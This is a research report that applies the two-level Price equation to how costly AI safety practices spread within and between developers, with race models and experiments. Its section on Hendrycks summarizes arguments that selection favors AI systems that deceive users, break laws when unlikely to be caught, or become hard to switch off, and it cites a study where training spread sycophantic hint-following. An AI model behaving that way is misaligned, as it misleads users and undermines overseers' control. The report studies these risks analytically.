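# Selection on AI safety practices within and between developers: a Price equation analysis

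## The Price equation applied to AI developers

The Price equation is a formula from evolutionary biology for the change in a population's average trait. It splits the change into two parts. One part arises because members with different traits grow or reproduce at different rates, and the other arises because the members themselves change. George Price published the equation in 1970. Biologists have used it ever since in arguments about altruism, where a behavior that puts the individual at a disadvantage can still spread if groups of altruists outgrow groups of egoists.

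A costly safety practice lowers the risk to other people, but the team, product or AI developer that follows it loses time, money or performance. For example, a filter that screens every request to a chatbot adds delay and computing cost, and a round of testing before release can give rivals a few weeks' head start. Inside a developer, products that skip the practice may grow faster than products that follow it. But developers that follow it widely may grow faster than developers that don't, perhaps because customers trust them more. If both happen, the practice becomes less common inside every developer but can still become more common across the industry. The two-level form of the Price equation puts both effects on the same scale, so an analyst can see which is larger. No one appears to have published that calculation for developers' safety practices.

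### Trait, fitness and covariance

*Selection and Covariance* (Price, 1970) gives an example without genes, in which students take a course and their chance of passing varies with their IQ. In a version with invented numbers, four students start, with IQs of 90, 100, 110 and 120, and the student with 90 drops out. The trait, $z$, is IQ. Fitness, $w$, is the factor by which each member's presence in the population changes over the period, which is 1 for a student who finishes and 0 for the one who leaves. The average IQ is 105 among those who start and 110 among those who finish, although nobody's IQ has changed.

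Covariance is a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. To compute it, take each member's distance from the average on both quantities, multiply the two distances, and average the products. A quicker route to the same number is the average of the products minus the product of the averages:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,z) = E(wz) - \bar w\,\bar z$$

Here $E$ and a bar both denote an average over all members. For the students, $E(wz)$ is (0 + 100 + 110 + 120)/4 = 82.5, average fitness is 0.75 and average IQ is 105, so the covariance is 82.5 − 78.75 = 3.75. Dividing this by the average fitness gives 5, which is the rise in average IQ. This is the short form of Price's equation, which applies when traits stay fixed. If the course also raised the IQ of the students who took it, the short form would give the wrong answer, and the equation would need a second term to account for that gain.

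### The derivation

Take any population of units. Unit $i$ starts the period with trait $z_i$, grows by the factor $w_i$, and ends the period with trait $z_i' = z_i + \Delta z_i$. For simplicity let all units start at the same size. At the end, a unit that doubled counts for twice as much as a unit that stood still, so the new average is a weighted mean, in which each trait value counts in proportion to the growth behind it:

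$$\bar z' = \frac{\sum_i w_i z_i'}{\sum_i w_i} = \frac{E(wz')}{\bar w}$$

Multiply both sides by $\bar w$ and write $z + \Delta z$ in place of $z'$:

$$\bar w\,\bar z' = E(wz) + E(w\,\Delta z)$$

By the definition of covariance, $E(wz)$ equals $\mathrm{Cov}(w,z) + \bar w\,\bar z$. Put that in, move $\bar w\,\bar z$ to the left-hand side, and the full Price equation is there:

$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w,z) + E(w\,\Delta z)$$

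The covariance is selection. Biologists call the average of $w\,\Delta z$ transmission, but "revision" is a better word for AI developers because the term represents units changing their own practice. Each revision is weighted by fitness because, as Frank explains in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, a parent that leaves few offspring adds little to the average change between generations, however much those offspring differ from it. Similarly, a safety decision about a product that is about to fade away hardly changes the industry's average.

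Price derived this result by counting copies of a gene in parents and offspring, but no step in the derivation depends on genes, and he meant it to apply more widely. In a paper that was not published until later (Price, 1995), he hoped that his general concept of selection would do for a future "selection theory" what Hartley's concept of information had done for Shannon's theory of communication.

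### From one level to two

An AI developer is a member of one population, the industry, and is itself a population of smaller units. That is all the second level requires. Write $Z$ for a developer's average trait and $W$ for its growth over the period, and apply the equation to the population of developers:

$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(W,Z) + E(W\,\Delta Z)$$

The covariance across developers is the between-developer component. It is positive if developers with more of the safety practice grow faster. The within-developer component is the average of $W\,\Delta Z$, the change inside each developer weighted by that developer's growth.

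A developer's average can move for two different reasons, and a second use of the same equation separates them. For the units inside a single developer $d$,

$$W_d\,\Delta Z_d = \mathrm{Cov}_d(w,z) + E_d(w\,\Delta z)$$

Averaging this over developers and substituting gives the form that matters for AI safety practices:

$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar z = \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}(W,Z)}_{\text{between developers}} + \underbrace{E[\mathrm{Cov}_d(w,z)]}_{\text{selection within developers}} + \underbrace{E(w\,\Delta z)}_{\text{revision}}$$

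Price published a two-level version in 1972, working downwards from groups to individuals as above. Lehtonen, in *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory*, works upwards from individuals. He starts from the covariance over all individuals, leaving out transmission, and writes each individual's fitness as its group's average plus its own deviation from that average. The covariance then splits into between-group and within-group parts, which have the same values as Price's. The downward form needs weights because a developer three times the size of another has to count three times as much in every average and covariance taken across developers. Lehtonen's upward form doesn't need them because it is calculated over all the individual units.

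### Two developers

Imagine two developers, A and B, each with 100 units of usage. A costly safety check covers 80 of A's units and 20 of B's. The trait is 1 for a covered unit and 0 for an uncovered one, so a developer's average trait is simply its covered share. Suppose that each unit grows by this factor:

$$w = 1 + 0.5 \times (\text{its developer's covered share}) - 0.1 \text{ if the unit is covered}$$

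Carrying the check slows a unit by 0.1, but all of a developer's units benefit from the developer's overall record, for example through its reputation with customers. Lehtonen uses a fitness rule of the same form, in which an individual's own trait lowers its fitness and its group's average trait raises it.

In A, covered units grow by a factor of 1 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 1.3 and uncovered units by a factor of 1.4. In B, the factors are 1.0 for covered units and 1.1 for uncovered units.

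| | Covered at start | Total at start | Covered at end | Total at end | Share at start | Share at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 80 | 100 | 104 | 132 | 80% | 78.8% |
| Developer B | 20 | 100 | 20 | 108 | 20% | 18.5% |
| Both | 100 | 200 | 124 | 240 | 50% | 51.7% |

Coverage fell within both A and B but rose overall, an example of Simpson's paradox. This happened because A, which has most of the covered usage, grew by 32% while B grew by 8%. Across the two developers combined, covered units grew by 24% on average and uncovered units by 16%, even though covered units grew more slowly than uncovered ones within each developer.

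Average fitness is 240/200 = 1.2. A's growth of 1.32 is 0.12 above that average, and its coverage of 0.8 is 0.3 above the average of 0.5. B is below both averages by the same amounts, so the covariance across developers is 0.12 × 0.3 = +0.036. Inside each developer, the growth of covered units is 0.1 lower than that of uncovered ones, and the variance of the trait is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the covariance is −0.1 × 0.16 = −0.016. No unit has changed its practice, so the revision term is zero, and the sum is +0.020. Dividing by the average fitness of 1.2 converts these figures into changes in the covered share. Growth between developers adds 3.0 percentage points and selection inside them subtracts 1.3, so the covered share rises by 1.7 percentage points.

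The rise in overall coverage depends on the growth rule's assumed benefit of 0.5, which nobody has measured. If the cost of the check stays at 0.1, the benefit must stay above roughly 0.28, nearly three times the cost, to keep overall coverage from falling. The exact multiple depends on how much of the variation in coverage is between developers rather than within them.

The between-developer covariance also depends on the developers' weights. If A were three times as large, with 300 units of which 240 were covered, and B were unchanged, the covariance would drop from 0.036 to 0.027. An analyst who weighted the two companies equally would still get 0.036, which is a third too high.

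### Selection and revision

Suppose that at the end of the period A's managers switch off the check on usage that began as 10 covered units and has since grown to 13. The growth rates and both selection terms stay the same. The revision term, which was zero, becomes −13/200 = −0.065, larger in magnitude than the two selection terms combined. Covered usage is now 111 units out of 240, so the industry average ends at 46.3%. The change affected only an eighth of A's covered usage, but it turned the rise in the average into a fall. Switching off the check on a little over three of A's original 80 covered units would have been enough to cancel the rise.

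Revision can also increase coverage. If A leaves its check in place and a new law forces B to extend the check to usage that began as 20 uncovered units, the within-developer term is +0.110 and the average ends at 60.8%. Imitation of a competitor would also count in this term. The within-developer component can therefore be positive or negative even if the practice slows the growth of the units that follow it, because a company can still extend the practice to more of its business, either by choice or because a government requires it.

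Selection at one level looks like revision at the level above. Frank describes this for organisms. When some gene copies outcompete others inside an individual, the individual passes on a changed sample of its genes, and someone who looked only at parents and offspring would see biased transmission. Similarly, an outsider who has only company-wide coverage figures for A and B sees A fall from 80% to 78.8%, but can't tell whether managers removed the check from a few products or the unchecked products sold better. To separate the two, the outsider needs records of individual units inside the developer.

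Even then, the line between selection and revision depends partly on how the analyst defines the units. Suppose a developer replaces a model that had the check with a successor that lacks it. The change counts as revision if the analyst treats the two models as one continuing unit, and as selection if the analyst treats them as separate units, one shrinking to nothing while the other grows. The total change is the same either way.

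Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, made a choice of this kind one level further down, inside a single language model. Their population consists of pairs of a prompt and an answer, and the fitness of a pair is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. A flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model produces it, so a pair's trait never changes. The transmission term is therefore zero by construction, and selection accounts for all of the change in the average trait. The term is not guaranteed to be zero for traits measured in the model's internal activations, because training can change how the model represents a concept. For those traits, they kept it at zero by freezing the layers up to the point of measurement.

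Their experiment is also a clear case of unintended selection. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers, but the prompts contained a hint from the user. Where the training hints were right at least half of the time, the models followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The covariance, summed over the training steps, closely accounted for the change in hint-following. This behavior spread because it was correlated with correct answers during training. A safety practice inside a company could become more or less common in the same way, without anyone deciding that it should.

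### What counts as a unit, and as growth

In an AI company, the unit could be a team, a model, a product line or a quantity of usage such as a million requests, and the measure of growth has to match the unit. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025), the work closest to this report's subject, lists possible measures of an AI system's fitness within an organisation, including how often people use it, how much computing power it receives, how often its makers update it and how many new users adopt it. For whole groups, Harré suggests budgets, staff and the spread of the group's practices to others.

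Whether fitness is measured in usage or revenue can change the sign of the between-developer component. A developer that halves its prices and doubles its usage has a fitness of 2 in usage and 1 in revenue. If that developer is also the safest, the component may be positive in one measure and zero or negative in the other. Starting sizes must use the same measure as growth, so a calculation in revenue gives the coverage of the average dollar and a calculation in usage gives the coverage of the average request. Someone worried about harm to the public would probably want the average request, or a measure weighted by how dangerous each request is. Market share is convenient when total figures are hard to get. Average fitness is then always 1, so the components don't need to be divided by it at the end. In the example, A's share rises from 50% to 55% and B's falls from 50% to 45%, which gives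 a covariance across developers of +0.030.

Sales are only one route to growth. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of dangers from many interacting AI systems, counts choices by developers, consumers and regulators among the forces that determine which models people use, ban or copy. A banned or retired model has a fitness of zero. Price set the change in trait to zero for parents without offspring, so a dead product adds nothing to revision and its whole effect goes into selection. Copying is harder to handle, because when one company's model runs inside another's product, a unit that started in one company grows in the other. Price's two-level derivation assumed that nothing migrates between groups, but Lehtonen notes that the upward derivation doesn't need that assumption. A developer founded in the middle of the period is also a problem, because it has no ancestor in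 the starting population. Price allowed for populations with missing parents, but warned that the change in the average then needs a new interpretation. In an industry with many entrants, an analyst would have to report their contribution separately.

The trait can be a yes or no, a share, or a score. Price showed that if his equation holds for each of several traits, it also holds for any weighted sum of them, and he illustrated this with a made-up character that depends on three genes. An index that adds up, say, testing before release, monitoring and the screening of requests can therefore go into the equation unchanged. Each component for the index is the weighted sum of the components for its parts, so looking at the parts can show when a total near zero hides one practice spreading and another disappearing.

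### An identity

The derivation uses only the definitions of an average and a covariance, with no empirical claims, so the equation holds for any data, including fabricated data. Lehtonen calls general models of this type true almost by definition, and adds that they yield no predictions without further assumptions. In the 80/20 example, the equation gives 51.7% after one period because that is what the figures add up to. Predicting that the average will rise again, to 53.3%, in a second period requires assuming that the growth rule still holds, and that rule is not part of the equation.

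Frank stresses that the arithmetic also works for any grouping, with or without clear boundaries, and that most possible groupings are meaningless. If AI products were sorted by the first letter of their names, the equation would still give a between-letter component, quite possibly different from zero. Companies are better groups because the products of one company share budgets, managers and a reputation. Still, a positive between-developer component does not by itself show that safety contributed to the growth.

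The Price equation is useful for checking arguments about selection. Price recommended that anyone with a theory about why a trait evolved picture a scatter diagram of fitness against the trait, and ask whether the best straight line through the points would slope under the theory's assumptions. His examples were why human canine teeth don't protrude and why dolphins play. The change due to selection is exactly proportional to the slope, even when the line fits the individual points badly. AI developers require two diagrams, one with a point for each company and one with a point for each product inside a company. Anyone who claims that the market rewards or punishes safety ought to specify which diagram they mean.

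### Harré's equation for organisations

Harré, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, has written down a multilevel Price equation for organisations in which humans and AI agents work side by side. His basic form is

$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar\pi = \mathrm{Cov}_g(w^g,\pi^g) + E_g[\mathrm{Cov}_i(w_i^g,\pi_i^g)]$$

where $g$ stands for a group, $i$ for an individual in it and $\pi$ for performance: accuracy, speed, quality of output and the like. The trait is thus how well an agent does its job, and safety comes in only from the side. Harré is careful to keep performance and fitness apart, because a good team may fail to grow if the organisation gives it no room. Among his reasons why a better AI system might spread less is that the organisation holds it back out of concern about safety or control.

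The equation has terms for selection between groups and within them, but none for revision of the agents themselves. This simplification is common, and Lehtonen writes Price's own two-level equation in the same reduced form. It does little harm for genes, which offspring mostly inherit unaltered. It is much harder to defend for AI agents, because their makers can update them far faster than people change, and they can adjust their behaviour while in use. Harré lists both as distinctive of AI systems, and both are changes in $\pi$ within a single agent. If an organisation improved all its AI agents by the same update, their average performance would jump while both of Harré's terms stayed at zero.

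An extended version of the equation splits selection within groups into a human part and an AI part and adds two cross terms. One is the covariance between the fitness of humans and the performance of the AI systems they work with, and the other is the covariance between the fitness of AI systems and the performance of humans. These terms don't follow from the earlier derivation, which multiplies a unit's fitness only by that same unit's trait. They do follow if each unit is a human and an AI system working as a pair, with their fitnesses added together and their performances added together, because the covariance of two sums expands into those four terms. The equation is then sound, but it describes a population of pairs, so using separate figures for humans and AI systems will give a total that does not match the real change.

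Harré's appendix also weights every group equally, which is correct only if the groups are the same size. AI developers vary greatly in size.

He illustrates the framework with algorithmic trading firms, a failed scheduling system at Amazon, the body that coordinates internet domain names, and the lobster fisheries of Maine. He describes these cases without computing a covariance for any of them. His first open question is how to measure the cross terms with real organisational data.

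## The argument that competition selects against safety at both levels

On the most pessimistic view, AI products that skip a costly safety practice outgrow the same company's other products, and companies that skip it outgrow rivals that keep it. Both selection terms in the Price equation are then negative, so competition between companies offsets none of the loss within them. Revision adds to the loss because companies drop safety practices to keep up with competitors.

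In the 80/20 example, selection works against safety at both levels if customers don't care about a developer's safety record. The benefit then falls from 0.5 to zero, leaving only the cost of 0.1. Covered units shrink to 0.9 of their size, while uncovered units stay the same size. Developer A ends with 92 units and B with 98, and the covered share falls from 50% to 47.4%. Selection inside the two developers accounts for 1.7 of the 2.6 points lost, and the difference in growth between them accounts for the other 0.9. A shrinks more than B because more of its usage carries the cost. Under this growth rule, the between-developer component is negative whenever the benefit of a good record is smaller than the cost of the check. The pessimist therefore only has to believe that customers, investors and regulators reward safety too little to cover its cost, not that anyone punishes it.

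### Selection among AI systems

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Members of the population must differ (variation), later versions must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants must spread faster than others (differential fitness). Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three. Companies will adapt AI agents to different tasks and put them under different restrictions. Developers reuse designs, data and training environments even when they train a new model from scratch. Users will adopt some systems more widely than others.

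He adds that the Price equation formally justifies each condition. Without variation in the trait or differences in fitness, the covariance is zero. Without retention, revision could undo the effects of selection. But the conditions only establish that selection can act on AI systems. They don't establish its direction, because the sign of the covariance depends on whether safer systems spread more slowly.

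Hendrycks gives a separate argument for the direction of selection. He compares an agent ordered never to break the law with one ordered not to get caught breaking it. The two will behave alike most of the time, but the second can also break the law when doing so is profitable and unlikely to be discovered. He expects similar advantages for systems that deceive their users, or that become so embedded in a company's daily operations that nobody wants to switch them off. He calls such traits selfish, meaning that they help a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it.

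This amounts to claiming that the covariance over all AI systems is negative. Hendrycks doesn't divide it between the two levels. If a company runs both more and less restricted agents and gives more work to the less restricted ones, the effect is selection within developers. He also expects less responsible companies to impose weaker restrictions, which would put part of the variation, and so part of the effect, between companies.

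He cites the history of the field as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers later moved to deep learning, in which a system learns from examples or from its own play. This improved performance and versatility but sacrificed transparency and mathematical guarantees. The history is decent evidence that a property useful for safety became rarer, but it provides little evidence about either component. The average would have moved the same way if every laboratory had switched methods, which is revision, or if laboratories that worked with explicit rules had shrunk while others grew. Deep Blue's transparency also resulted from how engineers built such programs at the time, and was not a precaution that IBM took at its own expense.

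Hendrycks doubts that humans would be helped by group selection, the success of altruistic groups over egoistic ones, which is the standard reply to arguments of this kind. He argues that a group holds together only if no part of it would do better by breaking away, and that once humans contribute little, groups of only AIs will outcompete mixed ones. Competition between groups also tends to make members kind to each other and vicious to outsiders, as in chimpanzees, and humans would be the outsiders.

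Hendrycks's doubts are about groups of AIs, however, not companies. A product line that would grow faster alone can't leave its company, although staff can leave and found a rival. His doubts therefore leave open whether a careful company can outgrow a careless one.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) argues that businesses that follow rigorous safety procedures will be slower and risk losing to those that don't. This predicts a negative between-developer component. The paper's historical cases, however, show revision, in which a company adjusts its own conduct to a rival, rather than a careful manufacturer losing its market to a careless one. Ford faced growing competition from imported cars in the 1960s, under a president who liked to say that safety doesn't sell, and Boeing hurried to bring out a more fuel-efficient aircraft to compete with Airbus.

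### Speed against the risk of disaster

A race model can show when developers gain by neglecting safety. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers compete to complete $W$ steps of development. A developer that plays safe pays a cost $c$ in each round and moves at speed 1, while one that plays unsafe avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed $s$. The faster developer collects a small benefit $b$ in each round, and the first to finish wins a much larger prize $B$. Developers that tie share the winnings.

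Unsafe play risks a disaster in which the developer loses everything it has gained. The probability of disaster is $p_r$ for a developer that never takes precautions, and proportionally lower for one that skips them only some of the time. Each round of unsafe play also carries a chance of discovery, in which case the developer earns nothing for that round. The population contains three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and conditionally safe, which plays safe first and then copies the rival's previous move.

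When the finish is near, the final prize outweighs everything else, and two comparisons determine the outcome. Two safe developers share the prize after $W$ rounds, so each earns $B/2W$ per round. Two unsafe developers finish after only $W/s$ rounds, but each keeps its half with probability $1-p_r$, so each earns $s(1-p_r)B/2W$ per round. Both are better off with safe play when

$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{s}$$

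The second comparison is between safe and unsafe developers in the same population. An unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, worth $s(1-p_r)B/W$ per round, and the safe one gets nothing. If half of the population plays safe and rivals meet at random, safe developers average $B/4W$ and unsafe ones average $3s(1-p_r)B/4W$. Safe play earns more only when

$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}$$

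With a speed of 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and his co-authors call the range between them the dilemma zone, where everyone would gain if all played safe but unsafe play spreads. In their simulations of 100 developers, the always-unsafe strategy dominated when the disaster probability was 0.6, and the safe and conditionally safe strategies dominated when it was 0.9.

In the model, no developer grows or shrinks. Each compares its earnings with another's and tends to copy the other if it earns more, so any loss in the safe share is revision by imitation. If earnings instead determined how fast developers grow, the whole loss would count as between-developer selection. At a disaster probability of 0.6, safe developers in an evenly split population earn 0.5 for every 0.9 that unsafe ones earn, so the safe share would then drop from 50% to 36% in a single period. The same earnings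 can therefore make either term of the Price equation negative, depending on whether they affect developers' growth or which practices developers copy.

In the innovation zone, below the lower threshold, unsafe play spreads and also gives the racers the highest average payoff. That average leaves out everyone outside the race, the people a costly safety practice is meant to protect. Han and his co-authors extended the model to disasters that strike several racers at once, and the boundaries did not move. But including harm to the public would lower the threshold at which safe play is better for everyone, without changing the threshold at which developers choose it. This would widen the dilemma zone, which supports the pessimists' case.

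If the finish of the race is very far off, the benefits of each round matter more than the final prize, and safe and conditionally safe strategies take over unless the risks of disaster and discovery are both low. Competition therefore selects against safety only if the prize is large and developers believe it is close.

### Falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a short version of this race online. Each participant played a company with one competitor. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If the choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance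 of ending after each round.

Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Only a winner could then suffer a setback, which wiped out all of that player's earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs, with 2,888 decisions from the second round onward. Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that participants would play safer at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would affect their choices. Neither prediction held. The researchers added the 10% treatment later, and the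 remaining findings come from exploratory analysis.

A rival's last move was the best predictor of what a player would do. Its coefficient in the fullest regression was 0.607 (p = 0.002). For a player who had just chosen Safe and was at the average race position, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8. In a different kind of regression, planned in advance, the coefficient was smaller, at 0.282 (p = 0.057).

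The effect of falling behind is less secure than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest regression, each step of lead lowered the log-odds of an Unsafe choice by 0.296 (p = 0.048), so each step behind went with odds about a third higher. This holds only where both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. Without the first-round choice in the regression, the coefficient is −0.238 and not statistically significant. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the coefficients add up to a slope in the opposite direction, so a larger lead went with more Unsafe play. The researchers also caution that their coefficients are associations and don't isolate the effect of one move on the next.

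Each player stands for a whole company, so each switch between Safe and Unsafe represents a company revising its practices. The experiment supports the claim that one company's carelessness makes another more likely to be careless, but it can't test whether careless companies grow faster. Winners chose Unsafe more often than losers, but the rules guarantee this because both players have the same number of rounds and every Unsafe choice adds half a step. The experiment also had no customers who could leave an unsafe company and no competing products within a company.

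Under the payoff rules, a growth comparison can depend heavily on who meets whom. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, with a maximum risk of 90%, a company that always plays Unsafe can expect 12.2 units against one that always plays Safe, which gets 5.4. But two companies that always play Safe earn 59 each, and two that always play Unsafe can expect 6.8 each. If half of all companies are of each type and they meet at random, the safe ones average 32 units and the unsafe ones 9.5, even though the unsafe company comes out ahead in every mixed race. At a maximum risk of 60%, the unsafe average rises to 38 and exceeds the safe one.

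The results may also depend on who plays. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reran the game with frontier language models, whose policies were more extreme and less varied than those of the human players.

### More competitors

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of competitors affects safety. In the model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk that AGI ends in catastrophe but delays its arrival. If a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

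Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though each expects to lose from AGI. In the Harris School of Public Policy's account of the work (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so the firm may as well try to win.

More resources for each firm always bring AGI forward. They also raise the risk of catastrophe if the number of firms is above the critical size, but with fewer firms they can lower it, because firms put some of the money into safety. A cap on computing power could therefore raise the risk in an industry with only a few developers. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

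In the Price equation, this effect again falls under revision, because each firm moves resources from safety to speed as competitors enter. If all firms make the same move, they don't differ in safety, so the covariance across developers is zero however dangerous the industry becomes. Revision can also increase safety. In this model, a firm that credibly commits to slower and safer development gives its rivals a reason to slow down too, so it can make them more careful without outgrowing them.

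Competition may not be the only cause of haste. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the incentive to race into impatience for future profits, the part of the hazard that falls on others, and the contest with rivals. Impatience would still give a developer without rivals a reason to hurry.

### Cutting safety before the market does

Developers in these models cut safety because they expect careful developers to lose. If they cut early enough, they keep their market share, and the penalty they expected for being careful never appears in the growth figures.

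In the example where a good record brings no benefit, suppose A's managers notice B pulling ahead. By the end of the period, they switch off the check on 36 of their remaining 72 units of covered usage. The industry's covered share then ends at 28.4% instead of 47.4%. This revision accounts for 19 points of the fall, and the difference in growth between A and B accounts for less than one. Almost all of the fall therefore comes from a decision by A's managers, not from the market driving out safe developers. A developer makes the same kind of decision when it weakens its promise to pause because a rival is ahead.

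The managers may even be wrong about the market. If customers would have stayed with A, the managers gave up the check to avoid a penalty that didn't exist. The remedy also depends on whether careful companies actually shrink. If they do, someone has to make safety more profitable or carelessness more expensive. If they only fear shrinking, a commitment that rivals find credible might be enough.

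### Evidence that would count against the view

Other models of competition give less gloomy results. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither firm gains by departing alone. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are equilibria, and at high risk only restraint is. Under restraint, a firm that is behind still races until it catches up, but the leader holds back. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

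Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that the advantage of moving first can cause a race to the bottom, but that competition can also slow deployment, because firms may wait in order to free-ride on a rival's experience.

Much of what makes an AI system safer also makes it a better product. For that reason, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that fierce competition will produce considerable investment in preventing many types of accident, though it also finds signs that leading firms neglect catastrophic risks. Examples of profitable safety measures narrow the pessimists' claim to measures whose benefits go mostly to people other than the developer and its customers. They don't refute the claim, because it concerns only safety practices that cost a developer more than they return.

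Each part of the view could be wrong independently of the others. The claim about selection inside developers would be wrong if usage records showed that, among comparable products of the same company, those with the practice grew at least as fast as those without it. The claim about selection between developers would be wrong if companies that kept a practice after their rivals dropped it then held or gained market share. One such company could have succeeded for other reasons, so the pattern would have to recur across several companies and periods. The claim about revision would be wrong if developers that fell behind usually kept their practices without any law requiring it.

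A falling industry average would not confirm the view, because developers' revisions to their own practices can alone cause one. A between-developer component near zero would not refute it either, since the market may be indifferent to safety, or every developer may have cut its safety practices before the market could respond. Distinguishing these two explanations requires cases in which developers differed in safety long enough for any effect on their growth to appear.

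## The argument that the growth of safer developers can offset losses inside them

People with a more hopeful view agree with the pessimists that the within-developer component is negative. But they argue that developers with more of a costly safety practice outgrow the others, and that the gain from this growth can exceed the loss within developers, as it does in the 80/20 example.

### Altruists within groups and between them

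The argument goes back to Charles Darwin's *The Descent of Man* (1871). Darwin observed that the bravest men in a tribe, who freely risked their lives for others, would on average die in larger numbers than the rest, so bravery should become rarer inside every tribe. Yet a tribe with many such men would defeat most other tribes. Darwin counted this as natural selection too, but he had no way to compare the sizes of the two effects.

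The biologist William Hamilton used Price's two-level equation in 1975 to show that whether altruism spreads depends on how strongly altruists cluster in the same groups. Elliott Sober, a philosopher, and David Sloan Wilson, a biologist, later made the conflict between levels famous. Bourrat (2024), in *Independence and the Levels of Selection*, quotes their summary from 1994: "Groups of altruists beat groups of nonaltruists, but nonaltruists also beat altruists within groups." Bourrat adds that this conflict is only one possibility, and that selection at the two levels will often go in the same direction. The pessimists think selection on AI safety goes in the same direction at both levels.

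The hopeful view doesn't require companies to be well designed for their own success. In *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, Gardner (2015) distinguishes selection between groups from the much stronger idea that groups are adapted units. Selection between groups requires only that a group's average trait covary with its growth. Groups will look designed by natural selection for their own success only if there is almost no selection within them.

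Companies have an advantage over tribes here because managers can impose a rule on every product. If A ran the check on all of its usage and B on none, covered and uncovered units would not compete inside either company, so coverage would not fall within either one. Under the same growth rule, overall coverage would rise from 50% to 58.3% in one period.

Without such a rule, the offset may not last. If the growth rule in the 80/20 example continues to hold, overall coverage rises for eight periods and peaks at 59%. By then A has 84% of all usage, so B's slower growth hardly matters, and A's own coverage has fallen from 80% to 69%. From the ninth period on, the losses inside A exceed the remaining gain from growth, and after 18 periods overall coverage is below its starting level of 50%. Growth can keep offsetting the losses only if something keeps restoring the differences between developers.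 Managers might reinstate the check where it has lapsed, or new developers might start with high coverage.

### Competition between firms and trust inside them

The pattern that Darwin described may also occur in firms. A worker who slacks off gains at the expense of colleagues, but a firm full of such workers should do badly against its rivals. In *The origins of human prosociality*, Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2018) tested whether workers are more cooperative where firms compete harder. This is a prediction of cultural group selection, the theory that cooperative norms spread because groups that hold them do better than other groups. As a stand-in for cooperativeness, they used a standard survey question about whether most people can be trusted.

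Their weakest evidence comes from a single survey of about 600 American workers in 2004. They measured competition by the share of an industry's sales that went to firms outside its 50 largest. Where that share was 10 percentage points higher, workers were 1.9 points more likely to say that they usually trusted people (p = 0.011). The link was weak among workers with little experience and stronger among those with more years in the labor market, which suggests that it doesn't arise simply because trusting people prefer competitive industries.

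The researchers found stronger evidence in bank deregulation. American states lifted their limits on out-of-state banks in different years, for reasons that had little to do with trust. Credit became easier to get, and more firms opened and closed. Francois and colleagues compared trust in each state before and after its reform, adjusting for nationwide changes and the state's existing trend. Trust was flat before the reform and for about three years afterwards, then began to rise. Their preferred estimate is a gain of 1.6 percentage points per year after the reform. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in ProSocial World's *Does Competition Increase Trust?* (2021), puts the total at over 12 points after about a decade. However, easier credit may have changed much else in people's lives, and state averages can't show whether trust grew at work.

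A German survey that asked the same people about trust in 2003, 2008 and 2013 partly fills that gap. People who moved to a more competitive industry became more trusting on average, and those who moved to a less competitive one became less trusting (p = 0.016). Trust hardly changed among people who stayed in their industry. The effect is moderate. Henrich estimates that moving from an industry shared by three firms to one shared by four raises the chance of a trusting answer by about 4 percentage points.

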